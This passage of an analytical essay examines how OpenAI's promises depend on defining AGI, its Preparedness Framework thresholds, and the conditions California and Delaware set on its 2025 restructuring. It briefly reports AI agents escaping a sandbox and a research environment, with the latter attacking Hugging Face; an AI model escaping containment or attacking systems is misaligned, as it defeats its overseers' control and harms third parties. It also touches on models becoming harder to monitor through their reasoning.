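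A late trigger does more damage to some promises than to others. Under the October 2025 terms, a two-year dispute would have cost OpenAI a fifth of its revenue for two years, but a later payment could have reimbursed it. OpenAI wrote the stop-and-assist clause for the last stage before AGI, when it feared there would be no time for precautions. That stage could be over before a two-year dispute about whether it had begun was settled.

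The Charter partly avoids this problem because its typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Estimating that chance doesn't require identifying the moment AGI arrives, and the estimate can rise gradually past 50%. But the estimate still depends on what counts as success. A forecaster might give a rival a 70% chance of building AI that outperforms people at most computer work by the end of 2028, but only a 30% chance if physical work counts too. That forecaster would consider the clause triggered only under the first definition.

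The Charter gives no guidance on whether OpenAI could resume competing if a rival's chance reached 55% and then fell to 40% because the rival delayed a training run. A company that followed the clause strictly might stop and restart several times. A more sensible clause would require the forecast to stay above 50% for, say, six months, and would specify how OpenAI could return to the market.

A contract can have much less need for a precise definition of AGI if it names who decides whether AGI has arrived and sets a deadline for the decision. OpenAI and a partner could agree, for instance, that five named experts will vote every January on whether a particular model outperforms professionals at most tasks on a fixed list, and that AGI counts as having arrived if they fail to vote. This would guarantee a decision each year, though the experts might choose badly. Microsoft and OpenAI announced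 no deadline for their 2025 panel. The calendar dates that replaced AGI in their revenue-sharing terms are easy to apply, but they don't move if AGI arrives earlier or later than expected.

### Has AGI arrived? Four tests in December 2026

Whether AGI exists depends on the definition. The table applies three tests for AGI that OpenAI and Microsoft have used or announced. It also applies a narrower test from OpenAI's safety policy, which labels a model "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research.

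| Test | Answer | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Charter: AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Probably not for all paid work; arguable for work done on a computer | Whether physical work counts, and whether AI must do whole jobs or only tasks |
| The 2023 profit test: OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not if OpenAI must have earned the money; possibly if a forecast is enough | Whose forecast counts, and whether it covers future models |
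| The 2025 expert panel | No verdict | OpenAI would have to declare AGI, and the panel would have to exist still |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement | Apparently not yet | Evidence that AI can do AI research without people |

The Charter's test is the hardest to apply. Pachocki wrote in September that reasoning models could operate computers, work with people and each other, and carry out research projects. That covers a large part of office work. But Brockman explained his 80% estimate by saying that the models were "not fully connected to the world". Economically valuable work also includes physical jobs such as cooking, building and caring for patients, and according to Wallstreetcn, Altman still expected robots to be two or three years from a breakthrough like ChatGPT's.

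Physical work alone could determine whether AI outperforms people at "most" work. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of U.S. jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. AI that outperformed people at all of those jobs but no others would still fall short of "most", whether measured by jobs or by pay. It might qualify if measured by tasks, because nurses and builders also spend part of their day on records and plans.

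Direct measurements depend just as much on how researchers define the work. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. Experts rated the best model's output at least as good as a professional's on just under half of them. A month later the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, based on whole freelance projects, and the best AI agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Both benchmarks measured economically valuable work, but GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and all the necessary files, while the freelance projects were longer and less tidy. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither figure describes AI in late 2026.

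The profit test has a different result because it depends on what OpenAI can charge. OpenAI has not come close to earning $100 billion in profits, but the definition referred to the ability to generate them. Altman said in July that modest profits on trillions of dollars in revenue would easily pay for training new models. At a 5% margin, $2 trillion in revenue would yield $100 billion in a year. The investors who valued OpenAI at $852 billion presumably also expected it to earn more than $100 billion in profits over its lifetime.

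These are expectations about models that OpenAI has yet to build. OpenAI released several major models in 2026, and a model replaced within months is unlikely to earn $100 billion by itself. Gradual progress creates a difficulty because the profits come from a long series of systems, each slightly better than the last, and the contract would have to specify which of them count.

The expert panel has not given an answer because OpenAI has not announced a declaration of AGI for it to verify. Brockman's remark about the age of AGI was presumably not a contractual declaration. Nadella's reported view that AGI was not "anywhere close" suggests that Microsoft would have opposed a declaration in early 2026.

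The self-improvement test has the clearest answer. Pachocki wrote in September that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could be "sustained into recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. He listed an automated AI researcher among the things OpenAI was still trying to build. Ledge.ai reported in August that OpenAI's Astra model was already at the level of a research intern. An intern who needs supervision is well short of full automation, but AI could fully automate AI research while still being unable to do most physical work. The most dangerous of the four conditions might therefore be met before AGI as the Charter defines it.

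### Capability thresholds as an alternative

The self-improvement test comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

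These thresholds are easier to apply than the Charter's definition of AGI because OpenAI can observe its own researchers and time its own progress, without having to compare AI with nurses or builders. People can still disagree about whether a threshold has been met, since nobody can say exactly how good a "very good" engineer is. For the Critical threshold, the measure of speed can be met only after several months of accelerated progress.

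At High, OpenAI committed to stronger security, mainly to stop anyone stealing the model. At Critical, it committed to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The Critical commitment overlaps with stop-and-assist because halting development would also stop OpenAI from competing at the frontier, at least for a while. Unlike stop-and-assist, it doesn't depend on how close any rival is or require OpenAI to help anyone.

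Under the Charter, enough progress by a careful rival would oblige OpenAI to stop competing with it. The 2025 framework, by contrast, allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirmed that the risks had changed and publicly announced the adjustment. OpenAI needed some answer to careless competitors, and this one is defensible, but it makes the thresholds weakest in the kind of race that OpenAI feared in 2018.

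OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and says revision is "a built-in principle" meant to keep safety methods from becoming obsolete. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish such frameworks, and to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. The law makes it riskier to change a framework quietly, but still allows announced changes. Microsoft's AGI terms were vaguer than the thresholds, but OpenAI could not change them without Microsoft's consent. Pachocki seems aware of the framework's weakness, and wants policies like it to become "widely mandated safety bars", enforced by independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

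Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November 2026 would extend the idea to the whole industry. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a developer would have to prove its safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. That threshold may be close, since Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning.

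To track progress between thresholds, OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it on 22 November as a common basis for safety standards. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower scores mean better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely options, and 0.70 to about 2.0.

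According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the scores of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A government or a group of companies could write one of these numbers into a rule, which nobody could do with "most economically valuable work".

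A perplexity limit is precise but can still measure the wrong thing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the proposal but pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason, and a perplexity limit would have missed almost all of it. Scores also depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces, so they are hard to compare across companies. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, which means that anyone who sets a limit at 0.70 is guessing what a model with that score will be able to do.

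Perplexity would probably work better as a trigger for further testing than as a trigger for halting development. A score of 0.72 could require a company to bring in outside evaluators to test for specific abilities such as automated AI research. But as Constantin noted, OpenAI's proposal does not yet include a number for the first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. Until it does, it is less specific than the framework OpenAI already has.

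OpenAI has shown it can act on a warning sign without deciding whether AGI exists. In September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for training. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### Whether gradual arrival releases OpenAI from a promise

Someone can accept everything OpenAI says about gradual progress and still think it should keep its promises. Evidence about progress can't settle that question, which depends on what OpenAI promised and why. In the statements above, OpenAI's leaders often described progress as gradual but did not say what this meant for its promises.

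OpenAI would have a case for being released from its promises if they had made sense only if AGI arrived suddenly. By its own account, OpenAI did expect a sudden jump, but it wrote the Charter in terms of degree. AGI must outperform people at "most" valuable work, the rival must come "close", and the rival's chance of success must be "better-than-even". These words suit gradual progress at least as well as a sudden jump. OpenAI's reason for the stop-and-assist clause was its concern about a late race without time for precautions. That concern also applies to gradual progress, provided the last part goes quickly.

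Gradual arrival weakens the old exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence more. If each model is only slightly better than the one before, a partner who loses access at AGI keeps a model that is almost as good. Microsoft might have improved that model enough to catch up within a year or so, and the nonprofit's exclusive control of AGI would then have been worth much less than it sounded in 2019. This is a good reason to think the clause needed redesigning. An earlier cut-off, or one that reduced Microsoft's rights in stages, would have suited gradual progress better than letting the licence cover AGI.

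If AGI arrives gradually, with no clear moment at which to hand it over, the nonprofit can keep the promise that it would govern AGI only if it already has real control of the technology. Gradual arrival is therefore a reason to give the nonprofit stronger control from the start. It has no bearing on the profit caps, which never depended on AGI's arrival.

Some critics suspect that OpenAI changed its language for convenience. According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, said that dismissing the term "AGI" helped OpenAI avoid regulation while it kept building more powerful models. The timing makes this somewhat plausible, since OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft and two attorneys general in 2025. But Altman's doubts about the term are also reasonable, and many people who want strict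 regulation share them. OpenAI's motives don't determine whether AGI will arrive gradually, and they don't release the company from its promises.

Microsoft consented to release OpenAI from their AGI terms, and OpenAI would have needed that consent whether progress was sudden or gradual. Nobody has similarly released OpenAI from its Charter on the public's behalf. OpenAI also still defines its purpose in terms of AGI, a term Altman called not very useful, and restated that mission in its June 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit*. If AGI were too vague to support any obligation, it would also be too vague to support the mission, which is a legal purpose of both the Foundation and the PBC.

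OpenAI's newest promise is vague in the same way. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment. They didn't specify how to recognise superintelligence or a loss of control. People could also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision at a time, and a company could say at every step that it hadn't reached the limit yet.

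## What the state attorneys general required

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on about 20 conditions. None of the conditions depends on whether AGI has arrived, so the states don't have to determine whether it has. But this also means that OpenAI's duties to the states don't become stricter if it builds AGI.

### Why two states had a say

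OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice considered those people to be "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case, so Attorney General Kathy Jennings reviewed the deal on their behalf.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had a different kind of authority. His office's memorandum of understanding (MOU) with OpenAI cites a state law that makes the office responsible for supervising charities and protecting their assets (California Attorney General, 2025). The law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI's nonprofit does.

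Neither attorney general has the same power over a public benefit corporation as over a nonprofit. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned them that their authority extended only to the nonprofit's board. If that board could only elect the company's directors, the states could do little more than ask whether it had elected suitable ones. By bargaining for the nonprofit to control the company, the attorneys general also protected their own power over it.

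### The reviews

The consumer group Public Citizen first wrote to Bonta about OpenAI in January 2024. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. California wrote to OpenAI to ask about the plan and the value of its assets, with an answer due by 8 January 2025. When CalMatters (2025) asked whether OpenAI had replied, Bonta's office declined to comment on "an ongoing investigation".

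In April 2025 two groups of critics asked for nearly opposite remedies. About 60 nonprofits and labour groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta on 9 April to take legal action, as Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported. They wanted him to halt the restructuring until he had calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent charities, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. After that transfer, OpenAI could have become an ordinary company.

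Eight days later, Not For Private Gain argued in its open letter that no payment could replace the nonprofit's control. The signatories, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

The better remedy depended on whether the nonprofit really controlled OpenAI. Public Citizen thought it didn't, and wrote in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and soon took him back. On that view, it was better to take the money and give it to another charity that would use it for charitable purposes. The states instead chose to keep the nonprofit in control.

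OpenAI answered the petition on 15 May, ten days after announcing that the nonprofit would keep control. Its lawyers wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate that control. This was accurate by then, but the petitioners had written before OpenAI changed its plan and were responding to the earlier version.

The more important disagreement was over what the charity owned. The San Francisco Foundation's chief executive spoke of more than $300 billion in nonprofit assets, roughly the value of the whole company. That figure was too high because investors had valid claims to their capped returns. OpenAI replied that the charitable assets were mainly the nonprofit's equity interests, which it had never diverted to private use. OpenAI left out the value of control, saying it did not need to price control because the nonprofit was keeping it. But the nonprofit was about to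 give up part of that control.

OpenAI also cited Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, as evidence that a charity can properly control a business. It rejected the petitioners' comparison with the nonprofit health companies that became for-profit in the 1990s because those cases relied on a statute about health facilities.

Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. Bonta's investigation lasted a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Bonta was prepared to sue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Pledge to Stay in California Helped Clear Path*. Altman reportedly told Bonta in a call that he wanted OpenAI to stay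 in California and would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the deal.

The final text suggests this mattered. Six of the MOU's nine introductory clauses are about OpenAI's value to California, including its jobs and tax revenue. In the first numbered paragraph, OpenAI agrees to keep both headquarters in the state, as long as doing so is consistent with the mission and the directors' legal duties.

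### The conditions

The table groups the main conditions in the MOU by purpose. It leaves out the Charter and the rules for the Safety and Security Committee.

| Purpose | What OpenAI agreed to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them | Lasts only while the Foundation holds its Class N stock |
| Mission | The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation | Doesn't clearly prevent the Foundation from changing its own mission later |
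| Consent | The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N stock or take certain other steps | Lasts only while the Foundation holds its Class N stock |
| Access | The PBC gives the Foundation the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge | Access must preserve the value of the intellectual property |
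| Reporting | The PBC publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year; its senior staff are available to meet California's officials quarterly, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year | Sets no detailed contents for the reports |
| Notice | The Foundation tells California 21 days before it consents to any of four listed changes | Gives California no veto |

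The four changes that require notice are a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, an amendment that removes or materially reduces the rights of the Class N shares, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21-day notice period doesn't begin until California has all the material facts, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Three weeks is long enough to ask a judge to stop a transaction before it closes, though not long enough to try a case.

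The Foundation's right of access could become valuable if OpenAI builds AGI. The Foundation can no longer reserve AGI for itself, but it could ask to use the system for its own work, such as medical research. If the Foundation and the PBC disagreed about what the Foundation reasonably needed, the Foundation's board would decide. The PBC can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

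The MOU's mission condition may not prevent the Foundation from changing its purpose later. Under the condition, the purpose in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which may require only that the purpose be unchanged on the day of the deal. The list of changes requiring notice covers the PBC's mission but not the Foundation's. California could still challenge a new purpose under charity law, but it might not get advance notice.

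The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. But the purpose clause that Not For Private Gain quoted in April 2025, from a version filed in 2020, already said only that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The accusation therefore seems to be about other descriptions of the mission, not the legal purpose the states relied on.

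### AGI in the agreements

The MOU names AGI in three places. In an introductory clause, it credits California with the talent and ideas OpenAI needs "to ensure that AGI will benefit all of humanity". Paragraph 10 entitles the chair of the Safety and Security Committee to any additional information the PBC's board receives about the safety and security of AI and AGI. In paragraph 12, OpenAI agrees to keep taking measures to reduce the risks of AI and AGI "to teens and others". The MOU also refers to AGI indirectly, by adopting the mission in the Foundation's certificate.

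In all of these, AGI is a subject that OpenAI must consider or share information about. The duties begin with the restructuring, recur at regular intervals or depend on corporate decisions such as a sale. No paragraph would take effect or end if OpenAI said it had built AGI. By contrast, the contract that OpenAI and Microsoft announced the next day did have terms that would change at AGI.

Delaware's announcement uses the term only to describe the nonprofit's mission. Its list of commitments does not mention AGI.

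This design helps if AGI arrives gradually, because California can demand a report or a meeting without first proving that a model outperforms people at most paid work. But no paragraph requires OpenAI to give notice before it puts AGI to use, although it must give three weeks' notice before agreeing to move its headquarters out of the state.

The quarterly meetings, which can be held more often "as needed", partly fill this gap. OpenAI must give California timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission, and it would be hard to do that without discussing AGI. But this duty is weaker than a requirement to tell officials before a particular decision, when they might still influence it.

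### How California could enforce the MOU

If the PBC stopped publishing its annual reports, California could sue under the paragraph that requires them. The case would go to San Francisco Superior Court, where both parties have agreed to settle their disputes. California would have to prove only that OpenAI had broken the agreement, not that the directors had been disloyal or careless. The MOU sets no fines, so the judge would have to choose a remedy, most likely an order to publish.

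The agreement to use a California court was valuable to Bonta. In its May 2025 reply, OpenAI had declined to argue about the limits of his authority or about the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that a company's state of incorporation governs its internal organisation. But it could have raised those questions later. By signing the MOU, OpenAI gave California a claim based on contract as well as charity law.

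But the other party to this contract is the Foundation, not the PBC. Many of the paragraphs describe what the PBC will do, and the Foundation is responsible for using its control of the PBC to make sure that happens. A judge would probably be unsympathetic if the Foundation blamed a company whose board it appoints. The distinction would matter much more if the Foundation gave up that control.

A false statement would raise a different problem from a missing report. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring because he was relying on OpenAI's information and its numbered representations, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. His agreement depended on three conditions:

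- nothing about OpenAI's business changed so much that it would have to update the information;
- OpenAI had left out no facts material to the review;
- the nonprofit's board approved the deal.

The condition about changes to the business probably covered only the period before closing. If it had continued indefinitely, OpenAI's ordinary growth could have cancelled California's agreement within months. The condition about missing facts is more useful because Bonta or a successor could object if California discovered, even years later, that OpenAI had withheld something important.

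By then, however, an objection could not simply stop the deal. Investors have bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of stock since it closed, and a court would be reluctant to take that stock away, so giving the Foundation more stock would be a more practical remedy. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), members of the coalition EyesOnOpenAI, argue in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a court could require this if the Foundation received too little. They also write that no independent appraiser confirmed the price was fair. That seems too strong, given Moelis's work for Delaware, although Delaware's announcement includes no valuation from Moelis that outsiders could check.

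The MOU has no expiration date and ends only if both parties agree in writing, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI without asking the public. California reserved all its other rights. Its November 2026 lawsuit against the Foundation and the PBC, for example, relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

### Delaware's statement

Jennings's Statement of No Objection is an official's conditional decision not to oppose a transaction, whereas the MOU is an agreement with terms for disputes and termination. Despite their different legal forms, the two documents are very similar in substance. Not For Private Gain matched most of their paragraphs and counted 20 requirements altogether. It listed no match for California's promise about headquarters.

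The difference between California's agreement and Delaware's statement could matter if OpenAI broke a condition. California could sue for breach of its agreement. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings could argue that her decision not to object no longer stood, but the deal would already have closed. Her best course would probably be to sue the Foundation's directors for breaching their duty to the mission, using the statement as evidence of what OpenAI had promised, though a breach of duty would be harder to prove than a missed report.

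Delaware has its own advantages because its law sets the directors' duties, even under the California MOU, and because Jennings can represent the nonprofit's beneficiaries without relying on any agreement. Two days after the deal closed, the Financial Times reported her warning that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### Where the conditions are weak

The Foundation can give up the Class N stock that its control depends on. The MOU leaves this decision to the Foundation's board. If the Foundation no longer holds the stock, it loses its power to appoint directors and its consent rights, and the PBC could then change its mission without the Foundation's approval.

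The 21-day notice requirement covers amendments that weaken the Class N shares, but it doesn't mention surrendering them. Changes of control also require notice, and California would have a good argument that a surrender was one, because somebody else would gain the power to choose the board. The Foundation's directors would also have to explain how giving up control served the mission. But if California lost that argument or acted too late, its contract would be with a Foundation that no longer controlled the PBC.

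Aguilar and Bracy point out that, conversely, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary stock and still control the board through the Class N shares. But the sale would make its control less secure, because stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote. If every ordinary share has one vote, a Foundation with 26% of them can block a removal unless holders of about 90% of the other shares vote for it. If the Foundation held no ordinary stock, it could not block a removal supported by 67% of the shares.

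The overlap between the boards is a more immediate weakness. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, according to the Report Card. The same nine people could propose a change to the PBC's mission as company directors and approve it as charity directors. Under the MOU, annual training on their separate duties, provided by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, is meant to address this. The training may remind directors whom they are supposed to serve, but it doesn't provide independent review of their decisions.

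Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its three main committees. However, the PBC's own board decides who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain expressed concern that the board would be too lenient, because some directors whom OpenAI called independent had ties to it through other companies.

### Whether the states should have agreed

*Not For Private Gain* called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal but "inherently contrary" to its charitable mission. The December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control and, with it, nearly all the states' oversight of the business. The final deal preserved some of both.

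The group also thought oversight might become more active than before the restructuring. The states once had broader legal authority because the nonprofit managed the whole enterprise, but nothing required them to use it. Regular meetings and reports give officials a reason to keep paying attention.

Other critics thought the states should have refused. Public Citizen urged both to reject the plan for a $100 billion stake. After the deal closed, Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI’s unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). The reviews lasted more than a year, so "hastily" is unfair, although California signed only 17 days after OpenAI first gave formal notice of the final transaction. Toberoff is right that the states' decision doesn't make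 unlawful conduct lawful, and the MOU does not affect the parties' rights in other litigation.

The states look more effective when the outcome is compared with OpenAI's own December 2024 plan, which offered the nonprofit almost no control. But the nonprofit has less power than it had before the restructuring, and Obsolete described the result as regulators letting OpenAI "kill its profit caps", with some conditions.

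Refusal, however, would have left the old structure in the hands of a board that had been willing to give up control of the company. The states could have sued, but the case might have taken years and might not have produced better directors or a better structure. Conditions that OpenAI accepted in writing were a reasonable alternative.

I think the states could have asked for more. Some of OpenAI's investors had made their money conditional on the restructuring, so a long delay would have been expensive for OpenAI. The states could have asked for the terms of the Foundation's warrant to be published, and for notice before AGI was used or the Class N stock was surrendered. These requests would have done investors little harm and would have been modest compared with keeping the profit caps.

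The legal scholar Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, objected to leaving the decision to two state officials. He argued that attorneys general lack the resources and political will to hold such companies to account, and that different states might make conflicting demands. He preferred a federal charter for leading AI laboratories, with Congress or another single authority approving their structures. The states' demands did not conflict in this case, since Bonta and Jennings coordinated their reviews and obtained very similar terms. His concern about resources is harder to dismiss, because supervising OpenAI will take years and the MOU lets California recover its costs only when it reviews one of the listed changes.

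### What the states have done since

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI met the requirement for a second director who serves on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; the first such director was Zico Kolter. The MOU requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that one of the existing directors had to leave the PBC's board. But Delaware's announcement requires only two directors who don't serve on both boards. The Report Card accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but criticises OpenAI for putting two other new directors, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, on both boards in July.

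The Report Card also questions OpenAI's handling of conflicts of interest. About two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. The MOU requires a "robust" conflict-of-interest policy but doesn't prohibit contracts like this one. To find a breach, California would have to examine the policy and how OpenAI applied it.

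Both states have since used their investigative powers. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California subpoenaed OpenAI in late September as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also subpoenaed the company.

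The subpoenas only partly support Not For Private Gain's prediction of more active oversight. The states acted after a public attack on another company, and they could have investigated it without the 2025 agreements, so the subpoenas are poor evidence of how well the regular meetings and reports work.

OpenAI's planned stock-market listing has drawn more attention from other officials. Days after OpenAI filed its confidential paperwork in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users, children and personal data (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). A coalition of state attorneys general separately asked the U.S. stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to scrutinise OpenAI's filings so that investors could see any conflicts of interest and executives' dealings with the company (Bloomberg Government,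 *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*). Both actions concern consumer protection and securities law, not the 2025 conditions.

EyesOnOpenAI went further and asked the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed the risks of its unusual governance. In July, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that California, in reply to their public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. They didn't report what the investigation covered. There is no public sign that Bonta or Jennings has used the 2025 conditions to challenge the listing.

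They may have little basis for doing so. The MOU does not list selling ordinary stock to the public among the decisions that need the Foundation's approval or among those that require 21 days' notice. But companies often rewrite their certificates of incorporation before going public. If OpenAI's new certificate would materially reduce the rights of the Class N shares, the Foundation would have to notify California before agreeing to it.

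## The safety committee and the duty to consider only the mission

Two of the conditions that California and Delaware obtained now provide most of the safeguards that OpenAI once left to its promises about AGI. On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Both powers apply to any model, so nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived before using them. But no event requires anyone to use them, and OpenAI has kept some of the governing documents private.

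### What directors may consider

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against public benefit. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation removes that balancing only for safety and security issues, on which directors must "consider only the Mission" and not stockholders' "pecuniary interests" or anything else, according to the California Attorney General's MOU. The clause relies on a Delaware rule that lets a certificate restrict a board's usual freedom to manage the company.

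Suppose three more months of testing would cost OpenAI $5 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the danger of an early release. OpenAI's directors can't consider the loss to stockholders, so a director who votes for the delay doesn't have to show that stockholders will eventually benefit.

A director who wants to release the model could still bring up the money by citing the Charter's principle of technical leadership and arguing that losing $5 billion would let a less careful company take the lead. The clause allows this argument because it is about the mission, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the director was sincere or using the mission as an excuse.

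The duty also covers only some of the board's work. In its November 2025 analysis, Not For Private Gain called it unfortunate that the duty doesn't explicitly extend to other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. It also wouldn't normally cover setting ChatGPT subscription prices, raising money or choosing a cloud provider. In those decisions, the directors may balance the mission against profit like the directors of any other PBC.

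It is not always clear whether a decision concerns safety. Lobbying against a bill that would require outside safety audits could affect safety more than most product launches do. Charging a high price for a model that is good at hacking might be a way to limit who gets it. The MOU doesn't give a general definition of "safety and security", but it does count "all actions and decisions" that the committee's members take in that role. Tyler Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the committee can arguably decide its own purview. If he is right, the committee could bring a borderline question under the mission-only duty by taking it up.

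OpenAI has not published its interpretation. In a September assessment of how well OpenAI had kept its agreements with the states, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked it to release the contract language that would settle the question. The group also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract. The answer would be a good test of how broadly OpenAI reads the phrase.

Another limit is that the clause binds directors, while managers and engineers make most safety decisions. An engineer deciding how to isolate a model during a test may never consult a director. The mission-only duty affects that decision only if the directors supervise the people making it.

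The PBC can't amend the clause without the Foundation's written approval. California's right to 21 days' notice may not apply to such an amendment, because it covers changes to the PBC's mission and reductions in the Foundation's special share rights. If the two boards removed the mission-only duty but left the mission unchanged, they could argue that they didn't have to notify California. California would have a strong complaint, since OpenAI told the state that the certificate contains the duty, but the state might learn of the change too late to stop it.

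### How a model gets to the committee

The committee began with much less power. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman later left the committee. The board set out the committee's present authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024.

Before a release, OpenAI's own staff test the model. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders then brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. The committee therefore mostly sees evidence gathered by the same management that wants to release the model.

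The committee can ask for more evidence before it decides. Its chair, Zico Kolter, receives everything the PBC's board receives on safety. Under a Support and Services Agreement, the Foundation can also ask for the PBC's staff and models. Whitmer thought the agreement should let the committee call on particular employees and use computing power, depending on its terms.

If the committee is not satisfied, it can require "mitigation measures", which might include more outside testing, closer monitoring, or a release to a small group of customers first. It can also halt the release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore refuse a model that has passed every test in OpenAI's policy. Without that wording, it might only have been able to check that staff had applied the policy correctly.

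The PBC then has to comply, because it agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. If the company released the model anyway, it would breach that contract, and the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", according to OpenAI's description of its structure.

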